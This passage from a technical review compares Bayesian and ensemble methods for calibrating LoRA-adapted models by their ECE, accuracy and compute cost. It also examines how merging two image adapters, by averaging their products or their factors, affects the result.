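H is the curvature of the training loss at θ̂, and λ comes from the prior. If the loss hardly changes along a direction, the data barely constrain the adapter in that direction, and the variance is large. For 4.5 million weights, H would have 20 trillion entries, so the method approximates each layer's part of it as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. It also replaces the network with a linear approximation around θ̂. The Gaussian over weights then becomes a Gaussian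 over logits, which takes little compute to sample.

The distribution is centred on the trained adapter, so the model's answers change little. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results for Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. ECE fell from 31.0% to 7.4%, and accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.3%.

BLoB (2024), short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, learns the distribution during training. Each entry of A gets a mean and a variance, while B stays an ordinary matrix. Training minimises

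−E_q[ln p(D | θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

where q is the learned distribution. The first term is the average loss of adapters sampled from q. On its own it would usually shrink the variances, because the best single adapter fits better than a spread of adapters. The second term penalises q for moving away from the prior and so keeps some spread. To draw a sample, the program multiplies each standard deviation by a random number and adds the mean, which lets the gradient reach both.

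*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2026) tested BLoB on the newer Llama-3.1-8B with ten samples. On WinoGrande-S, BLoB had an ECE of 8.8% and an accuracy of 77.3%, while plain LoRA had an ECE of 17.0% and an accuracy of 77.9%.

### Uncertainty over rank

A rank-r adapter is a sum of r components, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Two methods put the uncertainty on these components, so they need only r extra parameters per adapted matrix.

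*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents BayesLoRA, which gives each component i of the adapter its own noise level αᵢ. An entry with mean μ in that component has variance αᵢμ². A penalty pushes the noise up, while the training loss keeps it low in components needed for the task. Training removes any component whose ln αᵢ exceeds 4, so it also determines the adapter's rank.

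In ordinary LoRA the components are not unique, since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R. Giving each component its own noise level removes most of this ambiguity. Doyle and colleagues prove, for a closely related family of distributions, that the components are unique up to order and sign when all the noise levels differ.

Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned for 5,000 steps, and ten samples were averaged. Pruning reduced the adapter from 4.48 million parameters to between 2.40 and 3.87 million, depending on the task. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 29.8% to 20.6% on WinoGrande-S and from 29.0% to 17.5% on ARC-Challenge, with accuracy within half a point of plain LoRA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, ECE rose from 3.2% to 6.9%. In separate experiments on DeBERTa, another language model, training took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long as with plain LoRA.

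Doyle and colleagues also tested the mean of the distribution as a single adapter. Its ECE on WinoGrande-S was 29.3%, almost the same as plain LoRA. Nearly all the improvement in calibration therefore came from the averaging, and a developer who folded the mean adapter into the base model would lose that improvement.

BLoB is much better calibrated than BayesLoRA and slightly less accurate. Over the six question sets that Doyle and colleagues used, BayesLoRA averages 78.2% accuracy and 12.8% ECE, against 77.6% and 5.1% for BLoB. They then gave BayesLoRA a higher starting rank and a weaker penalty, so that after pruning it had about as many parameters as BLoB, 6.7 million. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the results were:

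| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 82.1% | 8.7% |
| BLoB | 81.5% | 3.8% |
| BayesLoRA, larger version | 81.8% | 10.9% |

BayesLoRA's ECE is almost three times BLoB's, while their accuracies differ by less than the variation between random seeds. Doyle and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but BLoB looks like the better choice unless a few tenths of a point of accuracy matter a great deal. The extra parameters didn't help BayesLoRA's calibration either, since the smaller version had an ECE of 9.4% on the same task.

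Zhang and colleagues' method, DALorRA, switches whole components on and off. The update is BDA, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and component j is on with a learned probability. Training uses a smooth approximation of the ones and zeros so that the gradient can reach these probabilities. For each question, the model averages its predictions over ten random settings of D.

On Llama-3.1-8B, DALorRA had an ECE of 7.8% on WinoGrande-S, 3.1% on OpenBookQA and 1.8% on BoolQ, compared with 17.0%, 9.8% and 8.7% for plain LoRA. Its accuracy stayed within half a point of plain LoRA's on all three. Dropping a fixed number of components at random gave worse results than using the learned probabilities, even with the best choice of number.

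Zhang and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of ranking. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, they measured confidence by how often the sampled answers agreed. AUROC was 82.1% for DALorRA and 81.9% for BLoB, a difference well within the variation between runs. They give no figure for plain LoRA, so the test doesn't show whether averaging ranks errors better than a single adapter does.

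### A distribution over a small core

*Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025) presents B-LoRA-XS, which reduces the number of uncertain weights in another way. The update to W is BRA, where R is an r-by-r matrix and the only part trained. B and A are frozen and come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into rank-one pieces ordered by size, of which the method keeps the r largest. In a layer 1,024 wide, as in RoBERTa-large, R has 64 parameters at rank 8, while an ordinary adapter of the same rank has 16,384.

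The distribution over R is a Gaussian estimated from the values R takes during training. After the first 10 or 25 epochs, the program keeps training and records the running mean of R, the running mean of its squares and the last k deviations from the mean. With k = 10, it stores 12 numbers per core parameter, or 74,000 for all of RoBERTa-large at rank 8. Plain LoRA at rank 8 trains 0.8 million parameters, so applying the same method directly to LoRA stores 9.4 million numbers.

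Marszałek and colleagues averaged 15 samples on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of short English classification problems. They report that B-LoRA-XS had half of LoRA's ECE with a tenth of its parameters and similar accuracy. But as they cut the training set down to a tenth, B-LoRA-XS lost accuracy about as fast as the other adapters did.

The method worked less well on a larger model. In Dubovik and colleagues' follow-up experiments on Llama-2-7B, a rank-64 version stored 6.4 million numbers for its distribution, more than an entire ordinary adapter. It reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge only from 29.9% to 20.5%, with 62.3% accuracy. A Laplace approximation on the same kind of core stored 1.8 million numbers and reached a lower ECE of 7.9%, though its accuracy was still only 61.0%.

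Their best version trained B, A and R together and then applied the Laplace approximation to R alone. With an adapter of 10.1 million parameters, it reached 68.8% accuracy and 6.4% ECE on ARC-Challenge. The distribution over R needed only 16,000 numbers, while Laplace-LoRA used 5.6 million. The higher accuracy probably comes from the larger adapter, because a version with 4.2 million parameters had 65.4% accuracy and 10.0% ECE, no better than Laplace-LoRA. Still, it seems a model can be well calibrated when nearly all of its adapter weights have fixed values rather than distributions.

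The choice of B and A strongly affects accuracy when both are frozen. On ARC-Easy, the easier set of science questions, accuracy at rank 32 was 82% with matrices from the decomposition and 38% with random ones. Zhu and Zhang lost little by fixing a random A, presumably because they still trained B.

### Bayesian-LoRA and the cost of sampling

Bayesian-LoRA uses an idea from sparse Gaussian processes, which describe a large set of random quantities through a much smaller set. For each of A and B, the method learns a distribution over a 9-by-9 matrix U. To sample U, it draws Gaussian numbers and passes them through a small invertible network, so the distribution need not be Gaussian. It then multiplies U by learned matrices on both sides to expand it to the size of A or B, and adds a little noise. The product of the two sampled factors is the update to W. The training loss has the same form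 as BLoB's, plus a penalty for the noise.

If the distribution of U shrinks to a point and the noise disappears, the method reduces to an ordinary adapter. Lin and colleagues checked this on OpenBookQA with Llama-2-7B. A version with almost no randomness had 77.8% accuracy and 9.8% ECE, both within about 0.1 points of plain LoRA, while the full version had 81.6% accuracy and 5.7% ECE. They also trained with label smoothing, which can lower confidence by itself, but this comparison suggests that it did not cause the gain.

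The table gives resource use relative to plain LoRA with about 4.5 million parameters. The figures for BLoB and DALorRA come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two come from Lin and colleagues. Small differences in time may therefore reflect differences in software.

| Method | Extra stored numbers | Training time | Samples | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.98 million | 1.12× | drawn as logits | 4.4× |
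| BLoB | 2.13 million | 1.06× | 10 | 10.2× |
| DALorRA | 520 | 0.60–0.72× | 10 | 6.2–7.8× |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.42 million | 1.23× | 4 | 2.8× |

These methods add a much greater burden at inference than in storage or training. The operator of a service that answers many questions would notice a threefold to tenfold increase in computation long before noticing two million extra parameters. Bayesian-LoRA adds the least computation at inference, partly because it takes fewer samples. With two samples, it multiplies computation by only 1.5.

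DALorRA takes 30% to 40% less time to train than plain LoRA. Zhang and colleagues attribute the speedup to switched-off components, but the adapter accounts for such a small part of the arithmetic that skipping some components could not save that much time. A difference in implementation seems more likely.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

Lin and colleagues claim that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84% compared with plain LoRA. That figure comes from WinoGrande-S, where ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. Their results for WinoGrande-M imply a slightly larger reduction, 88%. On the other four tasks, the reduction was between 40% and 72%.

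Plain LoRA is a weak baseline for calibration, but Lin and colleagues also compare their method with temperature scaling. The table gives ECE in percent for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande-M | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
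| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 18.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

On average, temperature scaling achieves about 90% of Bayesian-LoRA's reduction in ECE. Temperature scaling's ECE is half of Bayesian-LoRA's on ARC-Challenge and slightly lower on ARC-Easy. The three Bayesian methods perform about equally well, and the oldest has the lowest mean ECE. On WinoGrande-S, the most favourable task for Bayesian-LoRA in this comparison, its ECE is 62% lower than temperature scaling's.

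The stronger argument for Bayesian-LoRA is its accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot improve. Bayesian-LoRA averaged 78.0% over the six tasks, compared with 75.9% for plain LoRA and 77.6% for BLoB. Its NLL was lower than temperature scaling's on four of the six tasks. But on WinoGrande-S its NLL was 0.79, worse than both temperature scaling's 0.68 and the 0.69 that results from giving each option probability 0.5.

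Temperature scaling helped much less with written mathematical reasoning. On competition problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it reduced ECE only from 12.2% to 10.7%, while Laplace-LoRA reached 7.1% and Bayesian-LoRA 5.8%. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, temperature scaling left ECE at 8.9%, and Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 6.3%. These are the Bayesian methods' best results against temperature scaling, which takes little compute, and the task is much closer to how people use language models now.

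Newer models also have less overconfidence to correct on the multiple-choice tasks. With plain LoRA, Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 4.3% on ARC-Challenge and 5.0% on OpenBookQA, and Bayesian-LoRA reduced these to 3.3% and 3.4%. An overconfident model's ECE cannot be much larger than its error rate, so ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises.

A difference of two or three points in ECE between methods is weak evidence that one is better calibrated. When Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of Bayesian-LoRA, its ECE fell from 4.9% to 2.7% on WinoGrande-S but rose from 3.0% to 7.9% on WinoGrande-M, where accuracy improved by two points. Results for the same method also vary between papers. For Laplace-LoRA with Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, Lin and colleagues report an ECE of 3.5%, Dubovik and colleagues 6.4% and Doyle and colleagues 8.7%, probably because they stopped training at different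 stages.

The BayesLoRA, DALorRA and B-LoRA-XS papers do not list temperature scaling among their baselines. This matters most for BayesLoRA, because its ECE on all six tasks is higher than what Lin and colleagues report for temperature scaling on the same base model. DALorRA's ECE is low enough that it might well beat a fitted temperature, but confirming that would require a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B.

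### Generating the adapter with a second network

HypeLoRA is meant to improve calibration without a distribution over the adapter weights or any averaging. A small network, called a hyper-network, produces the adapters for all layers of RoBERTa. Each adapted matrix has learned lists of 128 numbers that identify its factors, and the hyper-network turns each list into an A or a B. Trojan and Gebala expected that sharing one hyper-network across all layers would act as a constraint and make the model less confident.

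They tested two kinds of hyper-network, a plain multilayer network and a small transformer. The table shows results for the transformer, which did better overall. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation between predictions and labels, multiplied by 100. The SST-2 task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and its score is accuracy.

| Training | CoLA score | CoLA ECE | SST-2 score | SST-2 ECE |
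|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 63.9 | 12.0% | 95.0 | 4.6% |
| Hyper-network generates A and B | 64.4 | 11.9% | 94.8 | 4.0% |
| Hyper-network generates B, A random and fixed | 60.7 | 10.0% | 94.6 | 2.8% |

The full hyper-network does not clearly beat plain LoRA. Its half-point advantage on CoLA is smaller than its 1.75-point variation between seeds, and its calibration is about the same. Fixing A at random values lowers ECE, but it also lowers performance by three points on CoLA and almost half a point on SST-2. Trojan and Gebala suggest that the restriction works as a regulariser, which seems plausible because a fixed A leaves the adapter less freedom to fit the training set. A fixed A without the hyper-network would also be worth trying, since the two changes are separable.

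Full fine-tuning had an ECE of 13.6% on CoLA and 3.5% on SST-2. The full hyper-network is therefore better calibrated than full fine-tuning on CoLA and slightly worse on SST-2. The version with fixed A has lower ECE on both, but the difference on SST-2 is well within the variation between seeds. Plain LoRA has half the ECE of full fine-tuning on QNLI (deciding whether a passage answers a question), but a higher ECE on SST-2 and RTE (deciding whether one sentence implies another).

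Trojan and Gebala say that the shared generator needs far fewer parameters than LoRA, but the layer sizes they give imply that it needs more. The multilayer version has about 21 million parameters, while plain LoRA at rank 8 on a 12-layer RoBERTa has about 0.3 million. The transformer version's last layer alone has 1.6 million. A developer can discard the hyper-network after generating the adapters, so inference needs no more resources than with LoRA, but training needs more. The experiments include neither temperature scaling nor a change of data, and an ECE of 10% on CoLA leaves plenty of room for temperature scaling to improve calibration.

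### Calibration on different data

A calibrated model is most useful if it stays calibrated on questions unlike those it trained on. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA. They tested it on the two ARC sets, which contain science questions like OpenBookQA, and on four subjects from MMLU's exam questions (computer science, engineering, law and health). The table gives mean ECE in percent.

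| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC, two sets | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Calibration remains reasonably good under the small change but is poor under the large one. On the MMLU subjects, the Bayesian methods still have about half the ECE of plain LoRA, but their confidence differs from their accuracy by 15 points on average, which is too much to trust the stated confidence. Accuracy on these subjects was only 37% to 51%.

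A temperature fitted on familiar questions appears to remain useful on unfamiliar ones, at least when the model is overconfident on both. Lin and colleagues argue that a correction fitted after training becomes unreliable when the data change, and that uncertainty learned during training is more robust. Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest mean calibration error on MMLU, but temperature scaling is only three points behind, and its results varied by five or six points between seeds. BLoB, which also learns its uncertainty during training, did slightly worse than the fixed temperature.

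(The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Temperature scaling cannot change which option the model chooses, yet its accuracy on engineering was 44.4% and plain LoRA's was 41.2%, so the two rows must come from different training runs.)

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, also with adapters trained on OpenBookQA. DALorRA's ECE was 14.6% on college chemistry and 15.5% on college physics, compared with 32.5% and 38.4% for plain LoRA. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA had ECEs similar to DALorRA's. So did SoRA, at 13.9% and 16.2%, with a single adapter and no averaging. SoRA only penalises the adapter for using more components than it needs, so some of the benefit credited to averaging may come from restricting the adapter. However, SoRA was much less accurate than DALorRA on the ARC sets.

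A model could also use its uncertainty to detect unfamiliar text and withhold an answer. Dubovik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on CoLA and measured whether entropy was higher on text from two other tasks, SST-2 and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing).

| Method | AUROC, MRPC | AUROC, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LoRA with a distribution over all its weights | 0.44 | 0.48 |
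| Small core, single adapter | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Small core with a distribution (B-LoRA-XS) | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Putting a distribution over all of LoRA's weights raised average entropy on MRPC from 0.02 to 0.36, but AUROC fell below chance because entropy rose at least as much on familiar sentences. B-LoRA-XS did better, though overall it did not beat the same small core without a distribution. Its epistemic uncertainty, the part that only averaging can provide, separated familiar from unfamiliar text with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.64 for total entropy.

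## Averaging the predictions of several adapters

Instead of learning a distribution over weights, a developer can train a few ordinary adapters and average their predictions, forming an ensemble. Ensembles of whole networks tend to be accurate and well calibrated, but every member is another full copy of the model. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) replaced the copies with adapters on one shared language model of up to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, these ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, and adding regularisation such as strong weight decay typically helped further. In 2024, other researchers used adapter ensembles to study how fine-tuning affects existing knowledge in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and found that the model kept an unexpected amount of it even while overfitting.

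The most detailed experiments are on images. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, start from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and freeze it. They add adapters to the four matrices of each self-attention block, the part of a transformer that lets each position in the input draw on the others. Member i of the ensemble computes

zᵢ = Wxᵢ + BᵢAᵢxᵢ

where W is the same for every member and xᵢ is whatever that member's previous layer produced. Each member also has its own final layer. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' class probabilities.

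### Where the differences come from

Averaging helps only if the members differ. Mühlematter and colleagues train all members together on the same batches of images and start every B at zero, so the members initially differ only in their random A matrices and random final layers.

This is enough to make their updates point in different directions. Let G be the gradient of the loss for the full matrix W, and η the learning rate. Because B starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent leaves A unchanged and sets B to −ηGAᵀ, so the adapter changes W by −ηGAᵀA. With rank 8, each member follows the gradient only along the eight directions in its own A. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular (a typical cosine is about 0.04), so even members with the same G would make very different first steps. Mühlematter and colleagues found that the leading directions of different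 members' updates were still nearly perpendicular after training.

The size of the starting values matters too. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, Mühlematter and colleagues varied the gain, a number that multiplies the random entries of A. Raising the gain from 1 to 12 increased the accuracy of an eight-member ensemble from 85.4% to 88.1% and lowered NLL from 0.405 to 0.345. Higher gains brought almost no further improvement, and on CIFAR-100 they eventually raised ECE. The researchers attribute the improvement to diversity, since the members' weights became less correlated. But the first change to W contains A twice, so a larger A also makes each adapter learn faster. Without results for a single adapter at each gain, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better members.

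Members can also differ because of their training data. *POETS* (2026) trains ensembles of adapters on a language model's last layer. It gives each member its own random weights for the training examples and finds that this matters a great deal for diversity. It also finds that diversity increases between rank 16 and rank 256, whereas Mühlematter and colleagues warn that very high ranks reduce it.

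Surprisingly, their adapters disagreed with each other more often than the members of an ensemble of full networks did. However, the full networks all started from the same pretrained weights and differed at first only in their final layers. Networks pretrained separately would probably disagree more. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) find in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that language models disagree less when they share more of their training, and they name LoRA ensembles as a case where this limits diversity. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all members make, and adapters on one base model may well inherit the same errors from it.

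### Accuracy and calibration

The table gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. The full networks and the adapters in each row start from the same pretrained model.

| Data | Members | Single full network | Single adapter | Ensemble of full networks | Ensemble of adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 76.6 / 14.5 | 79.6 / 1.4 | 79.8 / 10.0 | 82.5 / 3.5 |
| HAM10000 | 16 | 84.1 / 13.9 | 83.2 / 8.5 | 85.8 / 10.5 | 88.0 / 3.7 |
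| iNaturalist (species) | 4 | 42.6 / 29.3 | 47.7 / 9.6 | 49.6 / 19.9 | 49.3 / 4.5 |
| ESC-50 (sounds) | 8 | 89.6 / 3.9 | 88.0 / 4.3 | 91.3 / 2.7 | 91.1 / 2.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 92.5 / 6.4 | 91.6 / 5.9 | 93.2 / 4.7 | 92.7 / 3.8 |

The ensemble of adapters has a lower ECE than the ensemble of full networks in every row. It is more accurate on CIFAR-100 and HAM10000 and slightly less accurate on the other three.

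On CIFAR-100, the low ECE comes from using an adapter rather than from averaging. One adapter has an ECE of 1.4%, and averaging the predictions of 16 raises it to 3.5%, because averaging lowers confidence while accuracy goes up. On HAM10000, a single adapter is overconfident, so averaging improves calibration.

Temperature scaling removes most of the difference in calibration between the two kinds of ensemble. Mühlematter and colleagues tried several temperatures on CIFAR-100, and the lowest ECE was 1.8% for the adapters and 1.9% for the full networks. Both values are slightly optimistic because each is the best in a sweep. At those temperatures the adapters still had better NLL (0.56 against 0.74) and better accuracy. Accuracy and NLL are therefore stronger reasons to average adapters than the ECE column above.

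Extra parameters don't explain the gain. A single adapter of rank 128, with 9.5 million trained parameters, had an accuracy of 77.0% and an ECE of 8.0% on CIFAR-100, worse than a single adapter of rank 8.

The adapter ensemble also detects unknown classes better than the full networks do, though again a single adapter provides much of the improvement. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknown ones, AUROC was 76.4% for a single full network, 74.8% for the ensemble of full networks, 85.9% for one adapter and 89.9% for the ensemble of 16 adapters. None of these models saw outliers in training.

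The HAM10000 results warrant some caution because Mühlematter and colleagues split the data by image, so photographs of the same lesion can appear in both the training and test sets. The choice of base model also mattered more than the ensemble. A single fully trained network with 5 million parameters and finer image patches reached 89.0% accuracy, more than the 16 adapters on the 86-million-parameter model in the table, though the single network's ECE was 9.6%.

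### Later tests and a convolutional network

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, repeated the comparison on newer vision transformers, using ensembles of four members. The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication. On CIFAR-100 the adapters again did best, with 88.2% accuracy and 1.1% ECE, compared with 85.4% and 3.9% for full networks. They also tested a set of pet photographs, limiting training to about 200 steps. There the adapters had an ECE of 9.0%, no better than a single network's 8.6%.

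For language models, Turkoglu and colleagues collect results on ARC-Easy with Llama-2-7B. An ensemble of five adapters had an ECE of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for a single model. BLoB, which samples from a learned weight distribution, had an ECE of 3.6% with ten samples, and accuracy was about the same. Averaging corrects the overconfidence of ordinary adapters only to the extent that the adapters disagree.

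The most relevant result for Zhu and Zhang's image adapters comes from a small appendix experiment by Mühlematter and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Averaging four adapters gave an accuracy of 78.4% and an ECE of 4.8%, compared with 78.0% and 4.6% for a single network and 81.6% and 4.1% for four full networks. Zhu and Zhang's main base model is also a ResNet-18, so the gains on transformers may not carry over to it.

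### Storage falls, computation does not

In the 16-member CIFAR-100 ensemble, each adapted matrix is 768 by 768, so a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 1,536 = 12,288 parameters. Adapting four matrices in each of 12 layers takes 589,824 parameters. The final layer for 100 classes adds 76,900, for a total of 666,724 per member and 10.7 million for all 16.

We estimate computation by counting one multiplication for each weight at each position. A layer of the base model has about 7.08 million weights and an image takes up 50 positions, so one pass through 12 layers needs about 4.25 billion multiplications. The adapters add 0.03 billion.

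| | 16 full networks | 16 adapters on one base model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 16 × 87 = 1,392 million | 87 + 10.7 = 98 million |
| Multiplications per image | 16 × 4.25 = 68.0 billion | 16 × 4.28 = 68.4 billion |

Storage falls by a factor of 14, while computation rises by 0.7%. The members share the weight matrix W, but after the first adapters their inputs x to the next layer differ, so Wx must be computed separately for each member.

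Mühlematter and colleagues nevertheless measured 14.8 milliseconds per image for the adapters and 83 for the full networks. The adapters were faster because the program ran them in parallel, while a software problem made it run the full networks one after another. On the sound model, memory limits forced the program to run the adapter modules in sequence, and the adapter ensemble was slower, at 74 milliseconds against 58 for the full networks. Turkoglu and colleagues, who used eight members on a small language model, report that both kinds of ensemble needed the same number of operations and took similar times.

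Training adapters saves no time either. An epoch took 1,832 seconds for 16 adapters trained together and 1,824 seconds for 16 full networks trained one after another. Training the adapters together also needed nearly eight times as much memory as training one full network. *Soft Specialists* (2026) suggests processing the adapters in smaller groups when memory is short, which still requires only one copy of the base model.

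*ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) reduces training time by getting all the members from one run. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves the adapter at the end of each cycle. This was competitive with saving full networks in the same way when the task was to label every pixel in images of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops. Turkoglu and colleagues reduce storage further by giving each member only its own singular values for W, which cuts the extra parameters for eight members from 10.3% to 1.0%. Both methods still need one pass per member at inference.

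### Averaging adapters trained for different failures

Every member of these ensembles learns the same task with the same loss, so their probabilities estimate the same quantity and averaging them makes sense. This reasoning doesn't apply to an outlier adapter and a corruption adapter, because they estimate different quantities.

The loss for outlier exposure makes the difference exact. Take an image, and let p be the probability of some class given that the image belongs to one of the K known classes. Let f be how common such images are among the known training images, and g how common they are among the outliers. With weight λ on the outlier term, the output that minimises the loss is

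q = wp + (1 − w)/K, where w = f / (f + λg)

As the image looks more like an outlier, w falls and q moves towards 1/K. A corruption adapter trained with AugMix has no outlier term, so it should ideally output p.

Suppose a ten-class classifier receives a photograph of a truck in fog. The corruption adapter gives "truck" a probability of 0.90. The fog makes the photograph look like an outlier, with w = 0.1, so the outlier adapter gives "truck" 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The average is 0.54, which is neither the probability that a known object is a truck nor a usable estimate of whether the object is known.

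The average can also rank inputs wrongly. Suppose the next image is a house number, which the corruption adapter wrongly classifies as one of the ten classes with high confidence.

| Image | Corruption adapter | Outlier adapter | Average probability | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in fog | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 | accept |
| House number | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 | reject |

The outlier adapter alone would rank the truck higher, but the average can't separate the two images. Averaging the logits instead, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call geometric pooling, does worse. It gives the truck 0.58 and the house number 0.70 if each adapter spreads the remaining probability evenly. Disagreement between the adapters is no better as a warning, because it would be large for both images.

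The numbers in this example are invented, and real adapters may behave better. Zhu and Zhang's AugMix adapter improved both accuracy and detection of unknown classes, so it may rarely be as confident about a house number as it is here. The experiments on LoRA ensembles all average adapters trained for the same task, so they give little reason to expect either the behavior in this example or something better.

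A more natural method is to keep the two outputs separate, taking the label from the corruption adapter and using the outlier adapter's confidence to decide whether to accept it. In the example, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.18 accepts the truck and rejects the house number. This method would also avoid the outlier adapter's loss of accuracy on corrupted images, although it could still reject too many of them. It needs two passes per image, whereas adding the adapters' weights together needs one.

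## Adding the two image adapters together

Zhu and Zhang merge the corruption adapter and the outlier adapter into one set of weights. For one layer, their rule is

ΔW = (1 − a)·B₁A₁ + a·B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the corruption adapter, B₂A₂ is the outlier adapter and a is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The merged layer uses W + ΔW. Zhu and Zhang set a = 0.5 in all their main experiments, so each adapter acts at half strength.

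If both updates were small enough for the logits to respond linearly, this merge would give the same result as taking a weighted average of the two adapters' logits. If the corruption adapter alone changes the logits by d₁ and the outlier adapter alone changes them by d₂, the merged adapter would change them by (1 − a)d₁ + a·d₂. In the invented example of the foggy truck and the house number, averaging logits ranked the two images in the wrong order. Real networks are not linear, and an update that raises AUROC by 13 points may not be small enough for this approximation, so only experiments can show whether merging has the same fault.

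### Averaging products and averaging factors

The rule averages the products BA. A program that stores A and B separately might instead average the two A matrices, average the two B matrices and then multiply. The result is a different matrix:

[(1 − a)B₁ + aB₂][(1 − a)A₁ + aA₂] = (1 − a)²B₁A₁ + a²B₂A₂ + a(1 − a)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Subtracting this from ΔW leaves an error of

a(1 − a)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

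*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ each multiply two matrices trained on different data, and that neither product corresponds to an adapter anyone trained.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), and let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1). With a = 0.5, the average of the products is half the identity matrix. Averaging the factors gives (½, ½) for both B and A, and their product has ¼ in every position. For the input (1, −1), the first matrix returns (½, −½) and the second returns (0, 0).

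Averaging factors can also give different results for two files that describe the same adapter, because the factors' signs involve an arbitrary choice. Reversing the signs of both B₁ and A₁ leaves the first adapter unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. But the averaged factors now give a matrix with rows (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼), which maps (1, −1) to (½, −½) and (1, 1) to zero.

This problem also arises in federated learning, where several organisations train on private data and a server averages their updates. Averaging the products is exact, but *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) notes that the average of N adapters of rank r can have rank Nr, up to the width of the layer. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) uses a singular value decomposition to cut the average back to rank r, which makes the result approximate. In the example above, the exact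 average has two equally large components, so cutting it to rank 1 would discard half of it. Someone who merges two adapters once doesn't need to reduce the rank, because ΔW can be added to W whatever its rank.

If the two adapters share the same A, the factor A₁ − A₂ is zero and the error disappears:

ΔW = [(1 − a)B₁ + aB₂]A

If the two adapters share the same A matrix, averaging their B matrices gives exactly the average of their weight updates, and the rank stays at r. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) keeps A fixed after initialisation partly for this reason.

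Sharing B would remove the error just as well but would probably reduce accuracy more. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, compared freezing A with freezing B on a small language model that had to answer in a fixed format. At rank 2, accuracy was 77% to 78% with A frozen and 58% to 65% with B frozen. An ordinary adapter about the same size as the version with B frozen reached 80%. Versions with A frozen had somewhat more trainable parameters, but their advantage remained when the researchers controlled for this.

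Even so, a shared A restricts both adapters. They depend on the layer's input only through the same r numbers, and *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) shows that training cannot reach a solution that needs other input directions. At rank 4, the adapters must handle both corrupted images and unknown classes using the same four numbers.

Zhu and Zhang train only B. They do not explicitly say that both adapters use the same A, but their notation suggests it. They define each adapter's contribution as its trained weights minus its starting weights, so a fixed A cancels and only B remains. They then average these contributions, which gives the exact average of the two adapters only if both have the same A. Anyone reproducing the method should use the same random seed for A in both adapters, or average the products of B and A instead.

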